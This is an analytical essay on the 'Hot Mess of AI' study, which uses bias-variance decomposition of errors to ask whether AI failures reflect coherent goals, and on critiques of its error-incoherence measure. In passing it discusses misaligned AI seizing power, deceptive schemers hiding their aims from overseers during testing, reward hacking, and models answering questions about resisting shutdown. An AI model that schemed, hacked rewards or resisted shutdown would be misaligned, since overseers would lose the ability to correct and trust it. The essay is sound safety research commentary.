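# Does variance-dominated failure show that an AI system lacks a coherent goal?

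## The finding and the conclusion drawn from it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write a reply a small piece at a time, usually drawing each piece at random from the more likely candidates. The same model can therefore reason differently about the same question on two attempts and reach different answers. Some AI researchers treat this variation as evidence about goals. They argue that if a model's mistakes change from one attempt to the next, the model is probably not making them in pursuit of a fixed aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made the fullest version of this argument in *The Hot Mess of AI* and tried to quantify it.

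### One question, ten runs

Suppose someone asks a model the same multiple-choice question ten times. The options are A to D, and C is correct. In one case the model answers B every time, so anyone who had seen nine of the answers could predict the tenth. In another it answers C five times, A twice, B twice and D once, so it is right half the time and no single wrong answer is the most common.

Putting the same task to the same model many times like this is *resampling*. Only the random choices in generation change between runs, and sometimes the example questions that the experimenter places in the prompt. The *target* is the answer that counts as correct, here C, and the *modal answer* is the one the model gives most often: B in the first version, C in the second. *Bias* is the part of the error that repeats across resampled runs, the distance between the model's typical answer and the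 target. *Variance* is the part that comes from runs differing from the model's own typical answer. With a suitable measure of distance the two add up to the whole:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that is variance. Over a set of questions, numbered *i*, the calculation sums the variances, sums the errors, and divides:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

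A value of 0 means that all errors repeat, and a value of 1 means that none do.

Each answer in the ten runs can be written as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the rest, so the target is (0, 0, 1, 0). A right answer is at a squared distance of 0 from the target, and a wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2. In the first version every run answers B, so every run has an error of 2 and none differs from the average answer. All of the error is therefore bias, and error-incoherence is 0. In the second version half the runs are wrong, so the average error is 1. The average answer is (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and its squared distance from the target is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.34. The remaining 0.66 is variance, so error-incoherence is also 0.66. Failure with error-incoherence well above one half is *variance-dominated*.

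Squared distance is only one possible yardstick. For their main multiple-choice results Hägele and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\text{Error} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f_\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here *y* is the target, *f*<sub>ε</sub> is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the options in one run, and *f̄* is the average over runs (a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1). The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The squared-distance version gave the same qualitative pattern.

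### What Hägele and colleagues measured

Statisticians usually study bias and variance by training the same kind of model many times, on different samples of data or from different random starting points, and measuring how far the resulting models disagree. In their tests of existing language models, Hägele and colleagues instead sampled repeatedly from each model without retraining it. This matters for any conclusion about goals, because retraining produces a new model that might have acquired new aims, whereas resampling holds fixed whatever aims training has left in the model.

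The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose members share a design but differ in size. All of them are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Hägele and colleagues explain in the blog post accompanying the paper that "frontier" refers to summer 2025, when they did the research.

Two of the tests were multiple-choice: GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The team ran the model thirty times on each question, three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. They also ran a format in which the frontier models stated a probability for every option instead of naming one. A model split evenly between two answers could then report 50% for each instead of having to pick one again on every run. The paper's main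 results for these models come from that format.

SWE-Bench tests programming ability. The model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results, on 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Automatic checks called unit tests grade its code. The team ran each model on the whole set thirty times. Each run yields a list of passes and fails, and the target is a pass on every check. A model that fails the same check in all thirty runs has bias on that check. If it passes in most runs and fails in a few, most of the error is variance.

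The remaining test comes closest to the worry about goals. It consists of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives or resist being shut down, and the answer labelled safe is the target. On one question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on almost every run, though the team chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set. In a second version of the test, the team removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. Free replies had no single correct form, so the team could measure how much they varied but not their bias.

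To check whether thirty samples were enough, the team drew a hundred from o3-mini on GPQA. The averages across all questions stabilized at around thirty samples. The estimates for a single question may not, since further runs can always produce a rare answer that the first thirty missed.

The clearest result is that, across all the tasks and frontier models, the longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that was variance. This held even when the team compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions, but their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Greater capability was linked to more incoherence in both a toy experiment with small models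 that imitate an optimisation procedure and a survey in which people ranked animals, institutions and AI systems. Averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence, and a larger reasoning budget lowered it slightly for most models.

There is disagreement about how to summarize the results on model size. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's abstract highlights the exceptions, and that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed flat or fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions. One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings in the paper's summary figure show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two are the toy experiment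 and the opinion survey. The third setting, where the result is mixed, should count most because it is the only one that tests working language models on real questions. The finding about length does not depend on how one weighs the experiments, and RobertM did not contest it.

### From scattered errors to missing goals

So far this is a finding about answers. The conclusion about goals draws on an older debate about what could go wrong with very capable AI. In the scenario that has worried researchers most, a system acquires a *misaligned goal*, one that differs from the goal its developers or users intended, and pursues it with more than human skill, perhaps seizing power because power is useful for almost any end. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the paper, pointed out that this scenario assumes a highly intelligent system will also be highly consistent. People are intelligent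 but often inconsistent, and a machine might likewise go wrong by acting in ways that serve no consistent goal.

Hägele and colleagues match these two possibilities to the two parts of the error. They write that failures dominated by bias correspond to systematic misalignment, the consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, while failures dominated by variance will resemble industrial accidents. The blog post illustrates the second kind with an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. Variance's share of the error grows with the length of the task, and people will give more capable systems longer tasks, so they forecast that advanced systems will tend to fail in "inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal".

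The forecast makes an exception for models trained towards a badly chosen objective. For example, a developer who wants code that works might reward code that passes the tests. A model that learns such an objective well will go wrong consistently. The paper therefore splits bias into two parts: the model's average departure from the objective it was trained on, and that objective's departure from the one the developers had in mind. The authors expect the first part to shrink, along with variance, as models improve, and they worry that the second will then make up most of the error. They did not think their own tasks contained much of this second part. In their forecast, they play down the possibility that a model will consistently pursue a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They therefore want safety research to give relatively more attention to badly specified goals and to reward hacking,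 in which a model exploits flaws in the way its training is scored.

### What the authors revised

The first versions of the paper (January 2026) and the blog post (February 2026) called the measured ratio simply "incoherence". RobertM's main complaint was that this word already has a meaning. An incoherent person reasons badly or works against their own ends, and readers told that AI systems grow more incoherent will understand the word that way, though the ratio measures something much narrower.

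An author of the paper accepted much of this. In the same discussion, the author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and listed two other kinds of coherence that the study had not examined: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single long transcript resemble one another. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. According to a later reply, the team had updated the blog post, which they regretted putting together much more hastily than the paper. Another LessWrong post, *From drift to hot mess failures*, adopted the narrower label because its author thought people had argued past each other by using one word for too many things.

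In the published texts the team settled on "error-incoherence". The current version of the paper uses it, as does the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference. RobertM had quoted the original blog post at length, which makes it possible to set some of its claims beside the revised ones:

| Original blog post | Revised blog post |
|---|---|
| "Our results are evidence that..." | "Our results are a piece of evidence that..." |
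| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |

The team also replaced a closing point about the dangers of unpredictable AI with a note on limitations. They explain that bias and variance need a well-defined target, which restricts what the method can establish about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. This is a substantial admission, because the misalignment scenario is about hidden objectives.

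The revised paper gives the ratio a more modest name but still makes the same inference from it about goals. The sentence about "any stable goal" remains in the paper's conclusion, and the blog post's summary still contrasts incoherence with systematic misalignment as the two forms a failure might take.

### The argument in steps

Hägele and colleagues do not present their reasoning as a formal argument, but a reader can reconstruct one from the paper and their replies to critics. The argument depends on the term *coherent goal*, which means roughly an aim that stays the same across the occasions considered and explains the system's behavior on them.

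1. The failures measured are mostly variance.
2. A system with a coherent goal would err consistently.
3. So variance-dominated failure indicates that the system has no coherent goal.
4. Consistent error, conversely, looks like a misaligned goal.
5. The pattern will hold for more capable systems.

The first premise, which is empirical, holds only for long, hard tasks. The paper describes errors as dominated by variance on the questions where models reason longest or take the most actions. Variance's share of the error can rise with length without exceeding one half, so the premise should not be extended to everything a model gets wrong.

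No experiment in the paper tests the second premise, which would require observing the errors of a system known to have a coherent goal. The premise is supported by an argument that one author made in the LessWrong discussion, after RobertM objected that the paper had assumed away deceptive schemers, systems that hide their real aims from the people overseeing them. The author replied that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it will consistently bring about one specific outcome that its makers do not want. That is plausible for a schemer that is free to act and able to get what it wants. But RobertM was talking about the period when people are still testing the system, when a schemer might behave well apart from ordinary mistakes and so look both friendly and "incoherent".

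The paper shifts between a weak and a strong reading of the third step. The weak reading is that scattered failures show that no *wrong* goal is behind them, and the strong reading is that they show the system has no stable goal of any kind. The phrase "any stable goal" suggests the strong reading, but the power plant story supports only the weak one, since a machine that is trying to run the plant and loses track of what it is doing still has the right goal.

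The fourth premise is the converse of the second, so either could be true without the other. Even if every system with a misaligned goal erred consistently, many systems without one might too. The paper's wording on this point also varies in strength. In the caption to its opening figure, bias-dominated failures only *look like* misalignment, while in the main text they *correspond* to it.

The fifth premise turns a result about models from summer 2025 into a forecast. RobertM thought the toy experiment, at least, offered approximately no evidence about superintelligent systems. In the discussion, the author replied by citing the record of scaling laws, the regular curves along which a model's error falls as developers add data, computing power and parameters. These curves have often held from toy systems up to the large models now in use, and the author expects measured relations between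 bias and variance to be a better guide to future systems than thought experiments are. But scaling laws project along size, and the study's own results on size are mixed. The forecast therefore relies on the results for longer tasks, and on the assumption that a far more capable model, given a task that takes it many hours, will make scattered errors, as the 2025 models did on tasks that were long for them.

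## What the variance share of error measures

The first premise of the argument is that the failures in the study were mostly due to variance. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how much error there is. A model can make fewer errors than another and still have higher error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio partly because it lets them compare the errors of models with very different abilities. Their critics think the number is easy to misread because it doesn't reflect the amount of error.

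### Small errors and stuck models

RobertM's first example in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If 0.000001 is the squared bias, error-incoherence is 0.001 divided by 0.001001, or about 0.999. RobertM asked why anyone should conclude from this that the model will not coherently pursue goals against their interests.

Sohl-Dickstein replied in the comments under the post that this would be a much better position. If such a model pursued a goal it hadn't been trained towards, that goal would probably differ from run to run and shift over time. The exception would be a model whose developers had directly trained it towards a bad goal.

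RobertM's imaginary model is reassuring, at least on the tasks that produced those figures, because its bias is tiny. Someone who fears repeated errors needs to know the bias itself, which can't be worked out from the ratio of 0.999. A model with a variance of 0.3 and a squared bias of 0.0003 has the same ratio but three hundred times as much error of each kind. A model whose variance and squared bias are both 0.000001 has a ratio of only 0.5, although it has the same squared bias as RobertM's model and a thousandth of the variance.

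The second example is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. On a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly, it is right a quarter of the time. Its errors are the same in every run, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0, which makes it perfectly coherent by this measure. RobertM added that a rock would also be perfectly coherent by this measure. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but thought that a rock has no score, because scoring it would require a training objective and some way to compare the rock's behavior with that objective. Another commenter, David Johnston, found the objection weak because the paper is about highly capable systems.

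That answer is fair for the forecast. But the results on model size compare weak models with strong ones, and a weak model can have a low variance share because it keeps giving the same wrong answers.

Sohl-Dickstein also defended the choice of a ratio. AI companies work hard to reduce their models' errors, but he argued that they don't meaningfully target the mix of bias and variance in those errors. A ratio therefore suits the question of what a very capable model's remaining failures will look like. It is much less suitable for judging whether a model has become more or less consistent.

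### When each run gives a single letter

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses the original study's data in an appendix to examine how the ratio behaves. The paper's main experiment looks for contradictions in models' answers to 175 open-ended questions. The re-analysis covers the multiple-choice runs of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, which are open-weight model families, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters. In these runs the model answers with a single letter.

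A run that answers B is treated as giving B a probability of 1 and every other answer a probability of 0. The Kullback–Leibler formula takes logarithms, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replace the zeros with 10<sup>−12</sup>. The negative natural logarithm of that number, *L*, is about 27.6. A run that names the target has an error of almost 0, and a run that misses it has an error of about *L*.

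Let *p<sub>g</sub>* be the share of runs that give the target answer and *p<sub>m</sub>* the share that give the modal answer. Graham and colleagues show that the three quantities are approximately:

$$\text{Error} \approx (1-p_g)\,L \qquad \text{Bias}^2 \approx (p_m-p_g)\,L \qquad \text{Variance} \approx (1-p_m)\,L$$

The first follows directly, since a share 1 − *p<sub>g</sub>* of the runs miss the target, each with an error of *L*. The second depends on how the formula averages the runs. Suppose a model answers A eight times and B once. An ordinary average would give A a probability of 0.89 and B a probability of 0.11. The geometric mean averages logarithms instead, which makes A outweigh B by about two billion to one, so the "average answer" is almost entirely A. If A is the target, the bias is practically 0. If the target is some other answer, the bias grows with the gap between A's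 share of the runs and the target's share. Variance is error minus bias.

So whenever the most common answer is correct, the formula counts nearly all the error on that question as variance, no matter how rare the errors are. To illustrate, Graham and colleagues made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original team's code. The table compares these scores with those the squared-distance version of the measure would give.

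| Right answer (A) | Wrong answer (B) | Wrong answer (C) | Error-incoherence, Kullback–Leibler | Error-incoherence, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

In the first row, the error is *L*/9, all of it variance. In the second row, the error is 8*L*/9, of which 7*L*/9 is bias and *L*/9 is variance, so the variance share is one eighth, or 0.125. The variance is the same in both rows because each model departed from its usual answer once in nine runs. The scores differ only because the first model's usual answer is right and the second's is wrong.

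The last two rows describe a model that slightly favours the right answer and a model that picks evenly among the options. Both score below the model that is right eight times out of nine. A score close to 1 can therefore belong to a reliable model that is occasionally wrong or to one that guesses almost at random, and these would suggest very different things about how the model works.

The original paper's check with squared distance does not remove the difficulty, because squared distance gives less extreme scores but puts the four rows in the same order, as the last column shows. When a model gives only the right answer and one wrong answer, its squared-distance score is the share of runs in which it is right, which is 8/9 in the first row and 1/9 in the second.

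### Why the ratio can climb as a model improves

Over a whole set of questions with single-letter answers, the constant *L* cancels out of the ratio:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\text{runs that depart from the modal answer}}{\text{runs that miss the target}}$$

A question that the model gets wrong in every run adds to this fraction's denominator but not its numerator. If a larger model learns to answer such questions, the denominator shrinks and the fraction rises, even if it changes its answers less often than the smaller model did.

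Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller one gets five questions wrong in every run and answers each of the other five correctly in seven runs. The larger one gets one question wrong in every run and answers each of the other nine correctly in nine runs.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that depart from the modal answer | 15 | 9 |
| Runs that miss the target | 65 | 19 |
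| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The larger model makes less than a third as many errors and changes its answer less often, yet its error-incoherence is twice as high. If it also learned to answer the last question reliably, its error-incoherence would rise to about 1.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a higher ratio can come from more error at a fixed level of bias, or from less error as bias falls. They say the second applies to their larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions. The ratio is correct, because most of the errors these models still make are scattered. But "larger models are more incoherent" is a poor description of models that have mostly stopped making repeated mistakes.

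Errors in the answer key can lower the variance share of error. The calculation treats every key as correct, so if a key is wrong and a good model gives the right answer in every run, the whole disagreement counts as bias. On easy questions, where large models make few real mistakes, a few wrong keys could lower the share noticeably. This might partly explain why error-incoherence falls with model size on easy questions, although neither paper tests it.

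### Four other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues argue that the effect of accuracy could by itself produce the reported rise with model size. To see what the models' answers were doing, they applied four more familiar measures to the same data:

- *Answer entropy* is a standard measure of how widely the answers are spread, and is 0 when every run agrees.
- *Self-disagreement* is how often two runs on the same question give different answers.
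- *Flip rate* is how often a run differs from the modal answer.
- *Lapse rate* is how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

The first three do not depend on the target, so they give the same result for eight right answers and one wrong as for one right and eight wrong. In both cases the flip rate is 1/9 and the entropy is about 0.35. If each of the three options is chosen three times, the entropy is about 1.10, the maximum for three options.

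Graham and colleagues compared the smallest and largest model in each family on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. Like the original study, they identified the hardest questions by how long the family's largest model reasoned. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. All four alternative measures were lower for the largest model in all three families. The same was true on GPQA, for both the full set and its hardest fifth.

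The two papers largely agree about the data, though they may seem to contradict each other. For single-letter answers, flip rate is variance divided by *L*. Graham and colleagues report that variance falls as models grow. Hägele and colleagues found this too, but they report variance's share of error, which rises on the hardest questions because variance falls more slowly than bias. The fall in variance is the relevant measure of consistency under resampling, and it shows that larger models in these families are not less consistent.

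The alternative measures also depend on accuracy. A model that answers each question correctly in 95% of its runs can differ from its most common answer in at most 5% of them, so flip rate must fall as accuracy approaches 100%. Lapse rate is a little more informative. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, and the additional questions are presumably harder. That should make lapses more common, but they became rarer.

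Hägele and colleagues give one count of changed answers that is not a share of error. On a large portion of GPQA questions, models changed their answer at least once across the runs. But with thirty runs per question, a model that gave something other than its usual answer at random in only 1% of runs would do so at least once on about a quarter of the questions.

By November 2026, none of the original authors had responded to the re-analysis in the LessWrong discussion where they had answered RobertM. Any response would presumably include Sohl-Dickstein's earlier distinction between the amount of error and its composition. That distinction would support using the ratio to describe the errors that remain, but not to measure how consistent the whole model is.

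### How far the re-analysis reaches

Graham and colleagues describe the original paper as claiming that coherence degrades with model size. The paper's claim is weaker, and it treats Llama 3 as an exception to the rise in incoherence on hard questions. Graham and colleagues also compare the alternative measures only between the smallest and largest models, so their comparison does not establish a steady decline through the sizes in between.

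A larger limit is that the closed forms apply only when each run gives a single answer. The frontier models' main multiple-choice results come from the format in which models state probabilities. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 in every run, its bias is about 0.51, its variance is 0, and its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead expressed its uncertainty by naming the right letter in six runs out of ten, its error-incoherence would be close to 1.

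Hägele and colleagues report that the two formats gave qualitatively the same results. This could mean that the effect of accuracy made little difference in practice, or that the models often stated probabilities near 0 or 1, in which case the formats nearly coincide. A model that states a probability of exactly 0 for the right answer still gets the penalty of 27.6.

Accuracy affects the error-incoherence of the frontier models on SWE-Bench, where each automatic check gives a pass or a fail. If a model passes a check in a share *q* of its runs, its error on that check is 1 − *q*, its squared bias is (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing the variance by the error gives *q*, so error-incoherence on a single check equals the model's pass rate.

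The multiple-choice safety questions also asked for one answer, so the approximations probably hold for them too. If so, a model that chose the safe answer to a question in 29 of 30 runs and a model that chose it in only 16 would both score about 1 on that question, with the unsafe answer making up the second model's other 14 runs. The difference between the two models matters to anyone deciding whether to trust them.

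### Longer reasoning is a separate finding

The re-analysis concerns model size. A separate claim is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer, and the effect of accuracy does not explain that rise. When Hägele and colleagues sorted the GPQA questions by average reasoning length, the questions with longer reasoning had lower accuracy and higher error-incoherence. An effect that raises error-incoherence as accuracy improves would tend to work against that trend. Bias and variance both grew with reasoning length in the frontier models, and variance grew faster.

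The comparison of longer and shorter runs on the same question is stronger evidence, because the two groups were about equally accurate. For the Qwen3 runs, which used single-letter answers, equal accuracy means that about the same number of runs missed the target, so the total error barely changed and the variance must have grown. These models' answers therefore varied more when they reasoned for longer than usual on a question. This is enough to support the first premise for long tasks, as a statement about the makeup of the errors.

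*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, accepts the correlation but disputes what it reveals about the models. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the options, while a long chain can support more. Longer runs would then end in a wider range of answers because of how the questions are built. The post goes too far in describing this explanation as completely independent of the models being tested, since a better reasoner would see through more of the bad arguments and so find fewer options plausible. But the explanation fits the data as well as the original one, and it does not require a model to lose track of what it is trying to do.

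## What it could mean to have a coherent goal

Models' answers vary more when the models reason for longer than usual. Whether this is evidence against a coherent goal depends on what "coherent" means, and people in this debate use the word for at least six properties. Some of these properties would make a system behave similarly from run to run, but a system could fully have others and still fail differently each time.

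### Patterns in the errors

Three of the six properties concern errors: making the same errors across runs, making few errors, and making related errors within one run. One of the paper's authors listed these three in a comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The study measured only the first. If a system makes the same errors across runs, variance makes up a low share of its error by definition.

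A system that makes few errors must have little variance, because variance is part of the error, but its variance share can still be anything from 0 to 1. Some criticism of the paper was about how few errors a system makes. One commenter called the paper's premise ridiculous because the AI industry is so eager to do well on METR's tests, which measure how long a task AI agents can complete. Agents that finish longer tasks have become more coherent in the sense that they make fewer mistakes that matter. That is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, since their claim is about the makeup of the mistakes that remain.

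The study's measure cannot detect whether errors within a run resemble one another. Imagine a programming task with ten automatic checks and instructions that allow two readings. One agent settles on a reading at the start of each run, choosing each one half the time. It passes all ten checks under the right reading and none under the wrong one. A second agent understands the task but makes random slips, so each check fails half the time, independently of the others. Every check has a pass rate of one half for both agents, so both have an error-incoherence of 0.5.

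The scores match because the SWE-Bench formula compares each check with its own average across runs and never compares two checks from the same run. Counting the checks passed in each run would distinguish the agents, because the first always passes none or all ten, while the second passes between two and eight in about 98% of runs. The first agent follows one interpretation throughout each run, which is much closer to what people mean by pursuing an aim.

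### Preferences that fit one utility function

Economists and decision theorists usually apply the word "coherent" to preferences. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a system's preferences fit the function if the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Circular preferences cannot fit any utility function. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap each item for the one they prefer, and end up with the original item and less money.

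John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, pointed out that a rock fails this condition even though it might seem to pursue a consistent goal.

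Consistent preferences would produce low variance if the system picked its favorite option every time. But a system can have a fixed ordering and apply it noisily. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a model of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, and fitted each outcome with a utility that has an average μ and a spread σ. The chance of choosing A over B is then

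$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fraction in brackets is 1, the system chooses A in about 84% of runs and B in 16%, though on average it values A more throughout.

Suppose an experimenter scores those choices by squared distance from a target. With two options, error-incoherence equals the share of runs that hit the target, so it is 0.84 if A is the target and 0.16 if B is. The system's preference is equally stable in both cases, but most of the error is variance if that preference matches the experimenter's and bias if it doesn't.

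Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent in the sense that their choices fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles. The models stated these choices in answer to short questions, and a model may not act on them in a long task. The team also presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that ignored the outcomes and always picked the first option listed would look indifferent between them.

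A good fit can also mean very little. If outcomes can be described in as much detail as we like, a robot that twitches at random maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it made and 0 to everything else. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this kind of point to argue that coherent preferences do not entail a goal in the ordinary sense. In a reply, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace agreed that a system could logically be coherent without seeming goal-directed, but thought this did not settle the question most people care about, whether advanced AI will *tend* to be goal-directed.

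### Behavior that a goal predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more practical test. People take what he called the intentional stance when they predict what something will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one improves the predictions.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In the simplest case a system makes one choice among *n* options. The researcher proposes a goal, written as a utility *U* for each option, and imagines a chooser that favors options with higher utility to a degree β. The score is how much better this imaginary chooser predicts the real choices than an even guess would, with β set to give the best fit:

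$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\beta(a)\big]-\ln\frac{1}{n}, \qquad p_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta U(a)}$$

The model that answered C in five of ten runs, and spread the other five over A, B and D, scores about 0.14 for the proposed goal "answer C". A model that answers C every time scores 1.39, the maximum for four options, and one that chooses evenly among them scores 0. So on this understanding of a goal, scatter does count as evidence against a goal, but only against the one the researcher proposed.

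It is easy for a goal to score high when there is only one choice to predict. The model that answered B ten times would score 1.39 for the goal "answer B", which only restates what it did. A proposed goal is useful when it predicts many decisions in different circumstances. The researcher must then decide which decisions to group together, because a goal may predict every decision within one run but almost none when thirty runs are pooled.

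### Parts that work together

A commenter under RobertM's post suggested that people on LessWrong were confusing two other ideas. *Relative coherence* is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. *Absolute coherence* is how much it can put together at all. One of the commenter's examples was Google, which is probably less coherent in the relative sense now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. Another was a student who learns the theorems in a textbook superficially and can then solve more problems, but has connected less of this mathematics to the rest.

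*Counting-down vs counting-up coherence*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar distinction. It describes "counting-down" coherence as avoiding visible waste, which is close to the commenter's relative sense.

Neither idea implies low variance across runs. A second commenter described a person who keeps making the same commitment and then abandoning it, even though their record shows they will do so again. The person's earlier and later selves work against each other, but the outcome is predictable. If an AI agent drafted a plan and then deleted it in every run, all of its error would be bias. A well-organized agent might reach its goal by a different route each time, or occasionally miss it for a different reason each time.

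The distinction also limits what we can infer about danger from either kind of coherence. The second commenter noted that a capable system may leave a good deal of internal conflict unresolved, because resolving it takes effort that could go toward the system's goals. So a less coherent agent could still overpower a more coherent but weaker one.

### What the 2023 survey asked

Hägele and colleagues present an opinion survey alongside their experiments, and its results depend heavily on which of these properties the respondents had in mind. Sohl-Dickstein ran the survey in 2023 with fourteen people from the same professional circle, all of whom had or were pursuing a PhD. Four listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five then sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. One person had two roles, but nobody rated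 both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants the hypothesis.

The instructions described coherence to raters in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behavior, how well that behavior matched a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. Raters also judged machine-learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

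Raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed sharply about coherence. The overall pattern was larger than the error bars, but Sohl-Dickstein warned that the disagreement was a reason to be suspicious of what the question had measured, since people may have understood it differently. He calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive.

In the later LessWrong discussion, the commenter who described the broken commitments argued that the three descriptions refer to different properties. The first two suggest an entity that wants something specific and easy to define, which would explain why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. The third is about parts that push in opposite directions. An agent with complicated values but no internal conflict could therefore seem incoherent by the first two descriptions and coherent by the third.

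A reader of the original post offered two other explanations for the pattern. For organisms, the reader thought raters had judged how simply each could be described. An oak tree in a box will not pull a lever for water when it is dry, but it feels coherent because a simple model describes most of what it does. For institutions, the reader pointed out that they become famous by being clever, well organized, or both. Among famous institutions, those weaker in one respect will therefore tend to be stronger in the other, even if the two are unrelated in general. Sohl-Dickstein had also suggested in the post that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand fewer of the things crows do.

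These explanations are hard to tell apart with rankings from eleven people. They matter for the 2026 paper because Hägele and colleagues reversed the coherence rankings and labelled the result "error-incoherence". No rater counted errors, compared repeated attempts or had a target for measuring bias. The rankings may show something about how people see intelligent things, but they cannot support a claim about how much of the error comes from variance.

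The pseudonymous writer gwern parodied the survey's conclusion by imagining amoebae who reason that humans are less coherent than they are and so are unlikely to threaten them, even though people kill amoebae whenever they pour bleach down a drain. RobertM considered this a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post. The parody does refute the idea that a less coherent agent cannot do great harm to a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein had already allowed for part of this in the post, noting that a system's raw ability might grow faster than its coherence falls, which would make it more effective overall. But the parody leaves open whether the less coherent agent has a goal, although people who pour bleach down drains usually do have one, which is to clean them.

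### Three hard cases

The table applies the six properties to a thermostat, a person with several unrelated projects, and a system that draws a new goal at the start of each run and pursues it competently.

| Property | Thermostat | Person with several projects | System that draws a goal for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors across runs | Yes | No, if only one project counts as correct | No |
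| Related errors within a run | Yes | Yes, while working on one project | Yes |
| Few errors | In ordinary rooms | Depends on skill | Only when it draws the intended goal |
| Preferences fit one utility function | Yes, over very few outcomes | Perhaps | Within a run |
| A goal predicts the behavior | In ordinary rooms | Project by project | Within a run |
| Parts work together | It has hardly any parts | Partly | Within a run |

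Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 diagram places a thermostat among things that are highly coherent but unintelligent. In an ordinary room, the goal "keep it at 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behavior very well. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat will leave the heating off while the room freezes, and it will make the same mistake every time. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that a fixed response to a stimulus looks like the pursuit of a goal only in narrow circumstances. The thermostat's errors have no variance, yet they give little reason to think that it is trying to keep the room warm.

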